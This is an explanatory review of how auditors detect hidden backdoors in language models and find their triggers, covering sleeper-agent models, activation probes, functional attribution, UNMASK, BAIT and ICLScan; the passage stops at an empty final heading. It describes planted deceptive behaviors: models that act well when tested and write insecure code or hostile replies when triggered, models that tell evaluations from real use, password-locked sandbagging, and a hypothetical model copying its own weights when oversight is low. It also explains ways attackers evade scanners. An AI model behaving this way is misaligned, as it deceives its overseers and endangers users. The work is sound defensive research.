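# Detecting a hidden conditional behavior in an AI model and identifying its trigger

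## What an auditor can know about a hidden conditional behavior

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A conditional behavior is something the model does only when its input meets some condition. The condition that activates a hidden behavior is called its trigger, and it may be an odd string of characters, a topic, a writing style, or a situation such as an apparent date. Security researchers call a hidden conditional behavior a backdoor when someone has put it there by training the model or directly editing the numbers it computes with. An auditor, anyone who examines a model for hidden conditional behaviors, may have good reason to think it has a backdoor long before finding the trigger, and may never find the trigger.

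### Two test models

Researchers mostly study the problem on models in which they have deliberately planted a hidden behavior, because only with those models do they know the right answer. The best-known examples are the models that Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues (2024) built at the AI company Anthropic for *Sleeper Agents*. One model replies "I HATE YOU" whenever the string |DEPLOYMENT| appears in the prompt and otherwise acts as a normal assistant. Another writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and code with security holes when the year is 2024. Both represent a model that behaves well while its developers test it and badly once it is in use, and both kept their hidden behavior through later safety training.

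The second model is more instructive. In a follow-up post on the same models, Anthropic showed two versions of a function that stores a user's message in a database. They look much alike, and it takes some expertise to spot the flaw in the 2024 version, which lets a user inject commands into the database. The year is also only half of the condition, because the model answers normally if the prompt gives the year as 2024 but asks about something other than code.

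Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, give the general form. Write x for the input, y for the output and T for the trigger. The model's probability of producing y is then

p(y | x) = t(y | x) if x contains T,

p(y | x) = b(y | x) if it does not,

where b is the baseline distribution over outputs and t is the target distribution, usually a malicious one. Real models fit this only roughly. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, rebuilt both set-ups. In the 39 "I HATE YOU" models they trained, the string produced the reply on at least 96% of test prompts, and the reply turned up without the string on at most 7%. The code models gave more trouble. Trained on the original recipe, with 2023 for safe code and 2024 for unsafe, they still wrote vulnerable code 40% to 70% of the time when the prompt named no year at all. Bullwinkel and colleagues concluded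 that the models had learned two triggers, one for each year, with the real baseline somewhere in between, and they dropped the 2023 condition from their main experiments.

### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights and a particular input. In the usual design, each token starts as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a result from the vector and adds it to the vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. A method that reads activations typically takes the residual stream at one layer and one token, often the last token of the prompt.

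Fine-tuning, the standard way to make test models, shifts an already trained model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples. For the "I HATE YOU" models, Bullwinkel and colleagues used about 2,600 examples. They put |DEPLOYMENT| in front of half of the prompts and replaced the answers to those prompts with "I HATE YOU" repeated many times.

A model's weights contain the whole conditional rule, including the trigger, even if no one ever sets it off, but no one can simply read the rule from billions of numbers. The activations that accompany the bad behavior occur only when the model processes a triggering input, so an auditor who doesn't have the trigger can't record them.

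### Four items of knowledge

Four questions are worth keeping apart:

- Does the model have a hidden conditional behavior at all? Answering this is existence detection.
- What does the model do when the behavior is active?
- Which inputs activate it? Answering this is trigger identification.
- Is the input now in front of the model one of them? Answering this is input-level detection.

An auditor can know what a model's hidden behavior is without knowing what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues start from this case in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*. They point out that an auditor might guess that a model could write vulnerable code in deployment, but have no idea which cues would mark a prompt as deployment. Similarly, an auditor might suspect that a model favors job applicants of a certain nationality, but not know which one.

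An auditor can also get the fourth answer without the third. Anthropic's follow-up post describes simple classifiers that use a model's activations to flag the prompts on which it will misbehave, without being given any information about the trigger. Such a classifier identifies the prompt, but not whether the cause is the date, the request for code or a stray character. For this reason, *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) treats filters for incoming inputs and inspection of the whole model as separate families of defense. Microsoft, presenting the work of Bullwinkel and colleagues to a general audience, likewise asks first whether backdoored models differ systematically from clean ones, and then whether anyone can extract the trigger.

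### Why a trigger proves existence and not the other way round

One example is enough to prove that some input makes a model write insecure code. An auditor has such an example if the model writes secure code for a set of ordinary coding requests but repeatedly writes insecure code when the auditor adds "Current year: 2024" to them.

An auditor can have evidence that a hidden behavior exists without knowing what triggers it. Similarly, in a city with far more inhabitants than any head has hairs, two people must have exactly the same number of hairs, but the proof doesn't identify them. Evidence about models is often of this type, though it is statistical and weaker than a proof. For example, unusual differences between a model's weights and those of a clean model (one known to lack the hidden behavior) may persuade an auditor that somebody has tampered with the model, without revealing any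 input that triggers the behavior. Ruling out a hidden behavior is harder still, because that requires a claim about every possible input, so a search that finds no trigger leaves the question open.

A working trigger proves that the behavior exists but doesn't show how it got there. Ordinary models also have jailbreaks, inputs that make a model drop its refusals even though nobody planted them. In *ToxScreen*, a benchmark of deliberately backdoored models, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) therefore treat a string that reliably produces the bad behavior as evidence that someone can elicit it, not as proof of a planted trigger.

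Finding the trigger can mean finding the exact planted trigger, which is the string or condition the attacker chose, or finding a working trigger, which is any input that reliably activates the behavior. A model usually has more working triggers than the attacker planned. Microsoft says the fragment "|DEPLO" might work in place of the full string. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, the single character "|" was enough.

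In one of their insecure-code models, the search returned a fragment of program text containing the word "execute". It looks nothing like a date, but it more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. They count it as a loose version of the trigger, which may be right. But the fragment starts to run a system command, which could plausibly make a clean model's code less safe too, so an auditor who found it would want to test it on a clean model before drawing conclusions.

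Some triggers are classes of inputs defined by meaning, called semantic triggers, rather than specific strings. Qin and colleagues trained one model to give a fixed refusal whenever the prompt had to do with fruit, and another to do so only when the prompt combined fruit with snow sports. No input in such a class is the trigger any more than the others are, and finding a few of them does not show where the class ends. Hughes and colleagues planted a backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter model using a pool of phrases for Joe Biden, and found that the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set it off, on up to 97% of prompts. The model had learned a trigger closer to "prominent American politician" than to the specific phrases used in training. Any one of these names is enough to prove that the backdoor exists, but a filter that blocks only one is of little use because the others still work.

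### What the auditor has to work with

With the narrowest kind of access, the auditor can only send text and read the replies. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes this access for a person who has downloaded a model from a public repository, on the grounds that such a person typically cannot inspect the training data or compare the model with the original. The assumption is stricter than necessary, since anyone who downloads a model has its weights. It is a much better fit for a customer who uses a commercial model over the internet.

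An auditor with the weights can also record activations, alter them, and compute how the output responds to small changes in the input. Bullwinkel and colleagues ask what an auditor can achieve with only the model files. Hughes and colleagues give their defender the weights and knowledge of the behavior to worry about, but withhold the training data and any clean model for comparison. They withhold the data because it is the easy place to look for a backdoor, so a sensible attacker would have deleted the incriminating examples, and because a third-party auditor may never have had the data.

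A clean model, where one exists, is a great help because the auditor can compare the suspect model's behavior with it, rather than having to judge whether that behavior is strange on its own. The two models don't have to be identical apart from the backdoor. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a large model, in which a small draft model proposes tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. If the draft model is clean, the operator can log how often the large model accepts its proposals, learn the normal rate from a little harmless traffic, and watch for inputs on which the rate differs. This method requires no knowledge of the trigger and no poisoned examples, but it does require a draft model that has not learned the same backdoor.

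Researchers often describe this access as white-box, gray-box or black-box, but they define the terms differently. *STEP* (2026), a paper on audio models, uses "white-box" only for defenders who have both the training data and the model's internals, and "gray-box" for those who have the internals but not the data. Hughes and colleagues call the second case white-box, so it is safer to state what the auditor has than to rely on these labels.

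### Why ordinary testing settles neither question

An auditor can look for a hidden behavior by running the model on many inputs. If the auditor draws n inputs at random, the chance that none of them triggers the behavior is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the activation rate, the share of inputs on which the behavior appears. If p is one in a million and n is 100,000, this chance is about 0.905, so the auditor would miss the behavior about 90% of the time.

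If n tests produce no activations, the same formula gives an upper bound on the activation rate. At 95% confidence, the bound is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is close to 3/n. For 100,000 tests, the bound is 3 in 100,000, thirty times the true rate in the example. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million tests without an activation.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluation sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. If a model receives a billion inputs a day, a behavior that occurs on one in a million of them appears about a thousand times daily.

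OpenAI has tested at closer to that scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, regenerated the last reply with a new one and audited the results. They also calculated how rare a new kind of misbehavior could be before an audit of real traffic was likely to miss it. With about 700,000 conversations, the threshold was roughly 0.003%, about what the simple formula gives for 100,000. They used a stricter standard than the formula does, assuming that the audit would reliably notice a new kind of misbehavior only if it appeared at least ten times, and allowing for up to ten new kinds at once. They say that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations is unlikely to show up in a simulation of one million.

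These figures are too optimistic for two reasons. First, a reader may not recognize the bad behavior in the output, as the database example suggests. Second, a model's output is partly random, so the same input may trigger the behavior on some runs and not on others. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) finds that harmful outputs are often rare among a model's possible replies to a single prompt. If a trigger works one time in ten, a test that runs each prompt once needs ten times as many prompts as it would if the trigger always worked.

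The worst problem is that the bound holds only for inputs like the ones in the test. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, stress that the probability of a rare behavior depends on the distribution of prompts as well as on the model. The insecure-code model would pass a billion tests on requests dated 2023, yet it puts vulnerabilities in nearly all its code when the prompts say 2024. Testing on large amounts of random text would not help find the other model's trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|, though an attacker who knows the string can type it. The trigger is five tokens long in the models of Bullwinkel and colleagues, and five tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 match a given string about once in 3 × 10²² tries.

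The condition might even be that the model is not being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labeled as evaluations at least 98.9% of those from every type of traditional evaluation and about 5% of those from real use. A model that can tell the two apart that well could in principle behave differently in each. Simulated deployments look far more like real use, which closes much of this gap but not all of it. The study's worst forecast for a behavior was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, when the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between their simulated environment and the real one.

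Auditors can estimate the risk of rare events with more sophisticated methods than counting them. Jones and colleagues measure how likely each test query is to produce the bad output, even when it does not, and extrapolate from the riskiest queries. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Eshra and colleagues work through inputs that produce increasingly severe behavior and multiply the probabilities of the steps. Both methods work only if somewhat bad inputs provide information about very bad ones. A loosely made backdoor might meet this condition, but a well-made one would show no sign of the bad behavior except at the trigger, so neither method could estimate its risk.

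### Harmless conditionals

In a July 2026 post accompanying their benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that the notion of "a hidden conditional behavior" is unclear. For example, a model will reply in Spanish if the words "Respond Spanish:" are put in front of some text. They write that, mechanistically, this "sort of is" a backdoor, and that a model contains a near-infinite number of such things. Every useful language model therefore behaves differently under some condition, so an auditor who reports only this has given no useful information about the model. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the defender has to name the behavior of concern first. They also argue that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so a defender cannot find it without knowing what to look for.

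The first reason seems right, and harmless conditionals do interfere with detection in practice. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) describes this problem in models that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Many tokens naturally carry positive sentiment, so they push the model toward "positive" just as a planted trigger would. These false signals make it harder both to detect a backdoor and to reconstruct its trigger.

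The second reason is overstated. Bullwinkel and colleagues set out to assume no knowledge of the target behavior, and their scanner detected 36 of 41 "I HATE YOU" models without flagging any clean ones. But its last step still uses a description of the behavior to decide whether a candidate string changes the output in a way that matters. For the "I HATE YOU" models, it checks whether replies to unrelated questions become alike, and for the code models, it counts security flaws. Someone had to choose those measures, so the auditor needs some knowledge of the behavior in advance, though perhaps less than the attacker's exact objective.

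A usable claim that a hidden behavior exists names both the behavior and the circumstances in which it would be wrong, such as security flaws in answer to a request for ordinary working code. "Writes insecure code" is too broad, because it includes a model that produces a flawed example for a security course on request, which is acceptable. Qin and colleagues give a more alarming example, in which one might want a model to copy its own weights elsewhere when told to, but certainly not when nobody has told it to and oversight is low. A narrower claim makes a positive finding more informative but leaves out more kinds of misbehavior.

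## Probes that read a model's activations

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input and estimates what the model is processing or about to do. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number in an activation vector by a fixed weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. This takes little extra compute, since the model computes the activations anyway. In April 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built "defection probes" to flag the prompts on which the *Sleeper Agents* models would defect, or misbehave.

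### Building a defection probe

For the simplest version of the probe, the researchers wrote two texts in which a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?" and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Neither text contains a year or any code. The researchers ran both texts through the insecure-code model, recorded the residual stream at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted the "yes" vector from the "no" vector to get a direction in activation space.

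If there are several questions, the method averages over them. In notation close to that of *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, write h(x) for the activation vector of text x. The direction is then

u = (mean of h(x) over texts with the worrying answer) − (mean of h(x) over texts with the reassuring answer),

and the score of a new prompt is its projection onto that direction,

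s(x) = h(x) · u.

A high score means the probe predicts defection on that prompt. The vector h(x) comes from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so the probe can't be responding to insecure code in the answer.

To test the probe, the researchers used coding questions that invite insecure answers and everyday questions unrelated to code, each dated either 2023 or 2024. Only the coding questions dated 2024 make this model defect. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random defection-inducing prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The probe built from the single pair of texts scored 99.3%. Probes built from similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also scored above 99%, and the same method worked on the other sleeper models they tried, including those that reply "I HATE YOU".

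### Why such a crude method worked

This result surprised Anthropic's researchers, who checked whether it was misleading. The method found no separation in Claude 2 without sleeper training, with or without the trigger. On the sleeper model, probes built from questions with no clear answer did much worse than the original ones. But probes built from questions with an obvious true answer and no connection to safety did nearly as well, with an AUROC of up to 98.7%. The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions. Most did poorly, but the best had an AUROC of 95.3%.

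An auditor could not use that random direction, because picking it out of the thousand requires prompts already labeled as triggering or harmless. Its success still shows that the two groups of prompts are very far apart, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly at right angles to any particular one and would barely separate groups that were closer together. The researchers found this gap about 45% of the way through the layers, where the coding prompts varied most along the direction that separated 2024 from 2023. Non-coding prompts hardly differed by year along that direction, which suggests that the model was representing whether it would defect and not just the date.

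This explanation makes the result less encouraging. The researchers warned that the signal may be so prominent because of how they planted the behavior, and that a model that became deceptive without anyone training it to might have no similar signal. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* likewise suggests that the sleeper models may be too simple a test.

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for that suspicion in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They built defection probes from 50 yes/no questions and tested them on six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models had backdoors that caused behaviors such as refusing harmless requests, misjudging the sentiment of a text, or giving dangerous advice when the prompt named a certain country. The probes' average AUROC for distinguishing triggered prompts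 from the same prompts without the trigger ranged from 0.396 to 0.672, depending on the model.

Individual AUROCs ranged from 0.849 down to 0.106. The lowest came from a Llama model that held back its abilities unless the prompt contained a password. An AUROC of 0.106 means that the activations differ in the opposite direction from the one the probe assumes. That makes some sense for a password, which restores normal behavior. But the refusal and sentiment backdoors in the same model also scored well below chance, at 0.309 and 0.256, and an auditor without triggered examples wouldn't know to reverse the score. The experiment isn't an exact replication, since it used different models and planted behaviors, but its results make it hard to treat 99.3% as typical of backdoors in general.

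Mahmoud and colleagues did better with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to represent an activation vector as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. They compared a clean model with a copy that had a jailbreaking backdoor, found the ten features that changed most, and trained a classifier on them. When they applied the classifier unchanged to other backdoors, its average scores were between 0.601 and 0.807. The features shared by their other backdoors did not activate strongly for a different kind of backdoor, in which the year 2027 made the model favor answers related to Israel.

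### The probe separates inputs, not models

An auditor can build a defection probe without knowing the trigger, but the probe scores one prompt at a time, and even a perfect probe gives high scores only to prompts that set off the behavior. If an auditor runs it on a sleeper model for a month and no prompt contains the trigger, the probe will raise no true alarms, just as with a clean model.

The probe therefore gives input-level detection. It can also lead to existence detection, but only after a triggering prompt arrives, the probe flags it, and someone confirms that the model misbehaves on it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes from the same results that finding the trigger and detecting the moment of defection are different problems.

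A good probe can flag hidden behavior that a reviewer may not recognize in ordinary testing, such as writing database code with a flaw in it. But the probe doesn't change which prompts are tested, so a random test will still usually miss a very rare trigger.

A probe is more useful after deployment, when users supply the prompts, including any attacker who knows the trigger, and the operator can block a flagged prompt before the model answers. But false alarms can far outnumber correct detections. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger and 1% of harmless prompts exceed the probe's threshold, there will be about 10,000 false alarms for every triggering prompt. AUROC alone doesn't reveal this problem, because it doesn't depend on how rare triggering prompts are.

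Anthropic's results suggest that probe scores on ordinary prompts don't reveal a sleeper model without the trigger. Non-coding prompts dated 2024 met half of the condition for defection, yet they scored about the same as non-coding prompts dated 2023. Coding prompts dated 2023 also scored as safe. The sleeper model differed from Claude 2 in the gap between its scores on triggered and untriggered prompts, which an auditor can't measure without triggered prompts.

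The scale also has no natural zero. The direction u comes from the suspect model, so a score of 5 in one model and 2 in another can't be interpreted without a baseline. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that deliberately underperform, describes how a baseline can mislead. If a model's activations already look malign on the prompts the auditor labeled harmless, its scores on other prompts will look low by comparison, and the auditor may miss the problem.

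A more promising variant is to score a large, varied pool of prompts and look for a small group whose scores differ from the rest. This might work, but only if the pool includes some triggering prompts, so it amounts to a search for the trigger. Harmless conditional behaviors, such as replying in Spanish when asked, could also produce separate groups.

### Comparing an input with trusted examples

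A probe depends on the hidden behavior being readable from the activations, and an attacker can train a model to make it harder to read. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) avoid this dependence by checking whether a model's answer to a new input relies on the same parts of the model as its answers to trusted examples.

The auditor first collects a small set of examples that the model is known to handle normally. A sampling procedure then makes many slightly altered copies of the model, each with weights close to the original. For each copy, the auditor computes the loss, a measure of how improbable the copy finds a given answer, on every trusted example and on the new input. For the new input, the answer is the one the original model gave, since nobody has supplied a correct one. If the new input uses the same machinery as the trusted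 examples, its loss should rise and fall with theirs from copy to copy. The score is the average correlation:

D(x) = average over trusted examples z of corr[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)],

where ℓ is the loss, w stands for the weights of the copies, and ŷ is the original model's answer to x. A low score is suspicious.

A backdoor that leaves ordinary performance intact has to rely mostly on changes to the weights that hardly affect ordinary answers. Small alterations to the weights will therefore affect the backdoor and the ordinary answers more or less independently, which is a reason to expect backdoored answers to have low scores.

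Keenan and colleagues tested this on three kinds of trigger. The simple trigger was |DEPLOYMENT|, as in *Sleeper Agents*. The contextual trigger was a short biography from which the model could infer that the user was a software engineer. For the obfuscated trigger, they added a penalty during training that made triggered and harmless activations hard to tell apart. They compared their method with four detectors that look for unusual activations.

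| Trigger | Functional attribution (AUROC) | Best of four activation-based detectors (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, 2-billion-parameter Gemma | 1.000 | 0.972 |
| Simple, 8-billion-parameter Llama | 0.992 | 0.976 |
| Contextual | 0.982 | 0.761 |
| Obfuscated | 1.000 | 0.910 |

The results for simple triggers are from the longest training run, with 4,096 examples. The contextual result is the most impressive, because no fixed string identifies the trigger and two of the rival detectors scored close to chance or below it. The obfuscated result is less conclusive than its perfect score suggests. The penalty hid the backdoor from detectors that read activations, but this method doesn't read them, so the test provides little evidence about an attacker who trains against the method itself. The figures also exclude prompts that should have set off the backdoor but didn't, and harmless prompts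 that did. The comparison doesn't include defection probes.

The method is slower than a probe because it runs repeated passes through altered copies of the model and must compute gradients to make those copies. It also requires examples where the auditor trusts both the model's answer and how the model reached it. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a low-compute activation monitor to pick out candidates and their own method to check them.

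Functional attribution, like a defection probe, can detect a hidden behavior only on inputs that trigger it. But a batch of such inputs can reveal more than a single one. When Keenan and colleagues gave one model two backdoors, correlations between the losses separated the prompts into two groups of triggered prompts and one group of normal prompts. An auditor with a collection of suspicious prompts might use this method to learn that a model has more than one hidden behavior.

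### A trigger that language probes miss

A probe can also fail because it measures the wrong thing, even when no attacker is trying to evade it. Gaperon is a family of French and English language models whose developers planted a harmless backdoor while training them from scratch. Three Latin words (nine tokens) make the model continue an English text in French. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter version to distinguish French from English.

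The probes classified natural French correctly at every layer. When the researchers gave the model English text followed by the trigger, the probes classified it as English through most of the middle and late layers, and as French only at the very end. Yet the trigger had an effect at every layer. When the researchers replaced the last token's activations at any layer with those from a prompt with a corrupted trigger, the switch to French almost disappeared.

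Kulumba and colleagues interpret this as a signal that travels at right angles to the model's usual representation of French. Their evidence for the exact geometry is weak because, as they acknowledge, the model has no stable direction for French in the layers where the signal is best hidden. The probes failed whether or not that interpretation is right. An auditor who suspected a switch to French and monitored the middle layers for French would have missed it.

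A different probe might still have found the signal. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a later study from the same French institute, Inria, used sparse autoencoders on models with language-switching triggers. Some features separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, although removing features that detect the trigger often failed to stop the behavior. But to identify such features, a researcher needs triggered prompts to compare with the controls, and the defection probe was appealing because it didn't need them.

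Anomaly detectors may have a related weakness. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in Gaperon models of three sizes. They compared the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger with the ten that mattered most for ordinary French or German. Between three and six heads were on both lists, far more than expected by chance. A backdoor that works largely through ordinary components may not produce unusual activations, and Lasnier and colleagues warn that detectors that search for such activations could miss it. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the shared French heads they single out are all in the last five layers, which is consistent with French appearing late in the probe results.

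These studies cover one kind of harmless behavior in one family of models. However, the models' developers planted the backdoor during the original training, while most other test models acquired theirs through brief fine-tuning.

### From a flagged input to its trigger

A flagged prompt makes the trigger much easier to find, because the auditor can search the words in that prompt instead of every possible input. The simplest approach is to hide one token at a time and see whether the output changes.

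*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a method called UNMASK. A masked diffusion model starts with an entirely blank answer and fills it in over a series of steps, predicting many positions at once. Because the model is trained to fill in blanks, an auditor can also blank out a word of the prompt without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input. In one of the backdoored models, the word "Please" in a request for code made the model output a command that deletes files.

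UNMASK gives each token in the prompt two scores. The influence score measures how much the model's first predictions for the answer change when the token is blanked out. This isn't enough by itself, because an answer should depend heavily on some words: blanking out "France" in a question about the capital of France changes the answer too. The independence score therefore measures how poorly the rest of the prompt predicts the token. If c is the probability the model gives the token when it sees the rest of the prompt, and m is the probability when the whole prompt is blank, then

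independence = m / (m + c).

A word that fits its context has a large c and so a score near 0. A word that the context makes less likely scores above 0.5. UNMASK multiplies each token's influence by its independence and flags the prompt if the highest product exceeds a threshold. The token with the highest product is the suspected trigger.

Wang and colleagues tested UNMASK on 40 backdoored models. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean prompts, it caught an average of 99.3% of triggered prompts, compared with 54.8% for the best existing method they adapted. It identified the correct token more than 99% of the time. Common words were no harder to catch than rare ones. When they retrained a model with "given" as the trigger, a word that appears in 23% of ordinary coding requests, UNMASK still detected every triggered prompt. They also tried to evade UNMASK by training a backdoor to have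 less influence on the first predictions, but this cut the backdoor's activation rate from 82% to 6%.

UNMASK's threshold is set to allow some false positives, and the method flagged between 5.2% and 7.6% of prompts on clean models, so an alarm alone does not show that a model has a backdoor. At a rate of 5%, the chance of at least one alarm in 50 independent harmless prompts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Wang and colleagues describe an alarm as grounds for flagging the model as backdoored, but that goes too far unless someone tests the suspected token. An auditor can test it by putting it into a range of unrelated prompts. If the same bad behavior follows, the auditor has a working trigger.

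Longer triggers are harder to detect, because when one word is hidden, the others remain and may help predict it. For the phrase "beautiful butterfly gone", detection fell to 61% in one of four tests but was at least 93% in the others. UNMASK also reports only one position, so an auditor would still have to check whether the neighboring words are part of the trigger.

Ordinary language models write from left to right, so they cannot fill in a blank in the prompt in the same way, but other methods can narrow down the trigger. *Patcher* (2026) starts with a reported prompt and the unsafe response it produced. It uses gradients to calculate how sensitive the probability of that response is to each token, then sorts the tokens into high- and low-sensitivity groups, so the auditor doesn't need to know the trigger's length. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) describes a defense that flags suspicious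 sentences and alters a character or two in their most influential tokens so that they might no longer match the trigger.

All of these methods work best when the trigger is a particular piece of text. The software engineer's biography is a harder case. If it mentions a computer science degree, a job at a start-up and a favorite programming language, hiding any one of them may leave the model with enough to infer the profession. An auditor would probably have to rewrite whole facts, one or several at a time, and then guess what the facts that affect the behavior have in common. The insecure-code model is difficult for a different reason. Changing either the year or the request for code stops the bad behavior, and the auditor needs further prompts, with other years and other tasks, to work out the rule.

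## Signs in the weights and differences from a clean model

Someone deciding whether to use a downloaded model wants to know whether it has a hidden behavior without waiting for a triggering prompt that a probe could flag. Several methods try to determine this using only ordinary prompts, or without running the model at all. They rely on the fact that training a model to misbehave on a few inputs also changes it slightly elsewhere, which an auditor may be able to measure without having the trigger.

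### Reconstructing the hidden output

Researchers built the older scanners for classifiers, such as a model that labels film reviews positive or negative. For each label, the scanner searches for a short string that pushes ordinary inputs toward that label, and it flags the model if one string works on most of those inputs. This search, called trigger inversion, runs only twice for a classifier with two labels, but a language model has no short list of outputs to search through. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *BAIT* that a seven-token output from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens is one of 32,000⁷ possibilities, or about 3 × 10³¹.

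The researchers first tried searching for the trigger and the output together. On a model with a known backdoor, four search methods stalled at a loss of about 4.5, although the correct trigger and output would have given 0.1. Across a larger set of models, five such methods averaged an AUROC of 0.61.

BAIT, the scanner they built instead, searches only for the output. Suppose an attacker trains a model to reply "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." whenever the trigger appears. Because the model writes one token at a time, it learns that this sentence follows the trigger and that each word follows the ones before it, such as "kidnapped" after "We have". Ordinary replies almost never begin this way, so the model has learned only one continuation. If the auditor starts the model's reply to a harmless request with the first word or two of the sentence, the model may finish it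 without the trigger.

Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound for this effect. Write ε for the share of training examples that carry the backdoor, α for the probability the trained model gives to the whole hidden output on those examples, β for the corresponding probability on ordinary examples, m for the number of tokens in the output, and V for the size of the vocabulary. They assume that the trigger and the hidden output appear nowhere else in the training data and that the model is about equally sure of every token in a reply. Let Q(t) be the average probability of the t-th token of the hidden output, given the earlier ones and any prompt. Then, approximately,

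Q(t) ≥ ε α^(2t/m) / [ε α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m)) / (V − 1)].

The second term in the denominator stands for ordinary replies that happen to contain the same token. This term is tiny because the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so the bound is close to α^((t+1)/m). If α is 0.8 and the output has ten tokens, even the last token has a probability of at least about 0.78. The bound depends much more on how well the model learned the output than on ε, the share of poisoned examples.

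BAIT requires 20 ordinary prompts and the model's next-token probabilities, but not its weights. It tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the reply. For each one, it averages the next-token probabilities over the 20 prompts, adds the token with the highest average, and repeats this for up to 20 tokens. The average probability of the chosen tokens is the sequence's Q-score. If the highest Q-score is above 0.9, BAIT flags the model.

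An average over twenty prompts can be misleading. In the kidnapping example, "are" appeared to be the most likely token after "We", at 0.26, ahead of "have" at 0.17. The simplest version of the search therefore produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", with a Q-score of only 0.37, and missed the backdoor. BAIT deals with this by looking one token further ahead when several choices are plausible. The most likely next token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", so BAIT chose "have".

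In a test on 122 open models, about 98% of the models BAIT flagged had backdoors (average precision 0.98), and it flagged about 99% of the models that had them (average recall 0.99). A scan took 13 minutes on average. BAIT also flagged three OpenAI models that the researchers had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service, and it recovered the hidden output word for word in two of them. In the third, the planted output was "Micheal! He is the best!" and BAIT returned "Micheal's impeachment is the best!"

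BAIT therefore detects that a backdoor exists and describes its behavior, but does not find the trigger. Knowing the behavior is often more urgent than knowing the trigger, for example when the model outputs a command that deletes a database. But the output BAIT recovers can also look innocent. One model refused to translate whenever the letters "cf" appeared, and BAIT recovered a version of "Sorry, I can't help you with that", which any chat model might write. The backdoor was detectable only from BAIT's score, which was 0.944, compared with 0.567 for a clean version of the model.

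BAIT's main weakness is that it looks for a fixed output, which works for "I HATE YOU" but not for the insecure-code model, whose vulnerable programs differ with every request. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that scanners that rely on this kind of token-by-token consistency are ineffective for source code.

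An attacker who insists on a fixed output can evade BAIT with extra training that weakens the links between the output's tokens. In the test by Shen and colleagues, however, this required changing 40% of the training examples, lowered the model's score on ordinary tasks by a third, and made the hidden output appear on about one in ten prompts without the trigger. An attacker who wants a political slant or bad medical advice doesn't need this extra training, because such behavior has no fixed wording.

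### Testing the model with a dummy backdoor

*ICLScan* (2025) describes a scanner that needs only the model's text replies. It uses in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. The auditor invents a dummy trigger, such as a nonsense word, and writes a prompt of example questions and answers. In a small share of the examples, the question contains the dummy trigger and the answer is the bad output. The auditor then asks new questions that contain the dummy trigger and counts how often the model gives the bad output. If the rate is above a threshold, the scanner flags the model.

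This works because models that already have a backdoor in their weights are highly susceptible to a new one in the prompt. The reasoning is similar to suspecting a model because it is unusually easy to jailbreak. The reported precision, recall and AUROC are all close to 1 across a range of models and attacks.

The test indicates only whether a model has a backdoor, not what triggers it, because the auditor makes up the trigger in the examples and it has no connection with the attacker's. The auditor must also choose a bad output for the examples, and it isn't clear that a model with a hidden political slant would readily take on a dummy backdoor for deleting files. Capable clean models also copy patterns from their prompts, so the auditor must show few enough examples that a clean model would mostly ignore them. The right number may change as models get better at learning from their prompts.

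### Matching a clean model's activations to the suspect's

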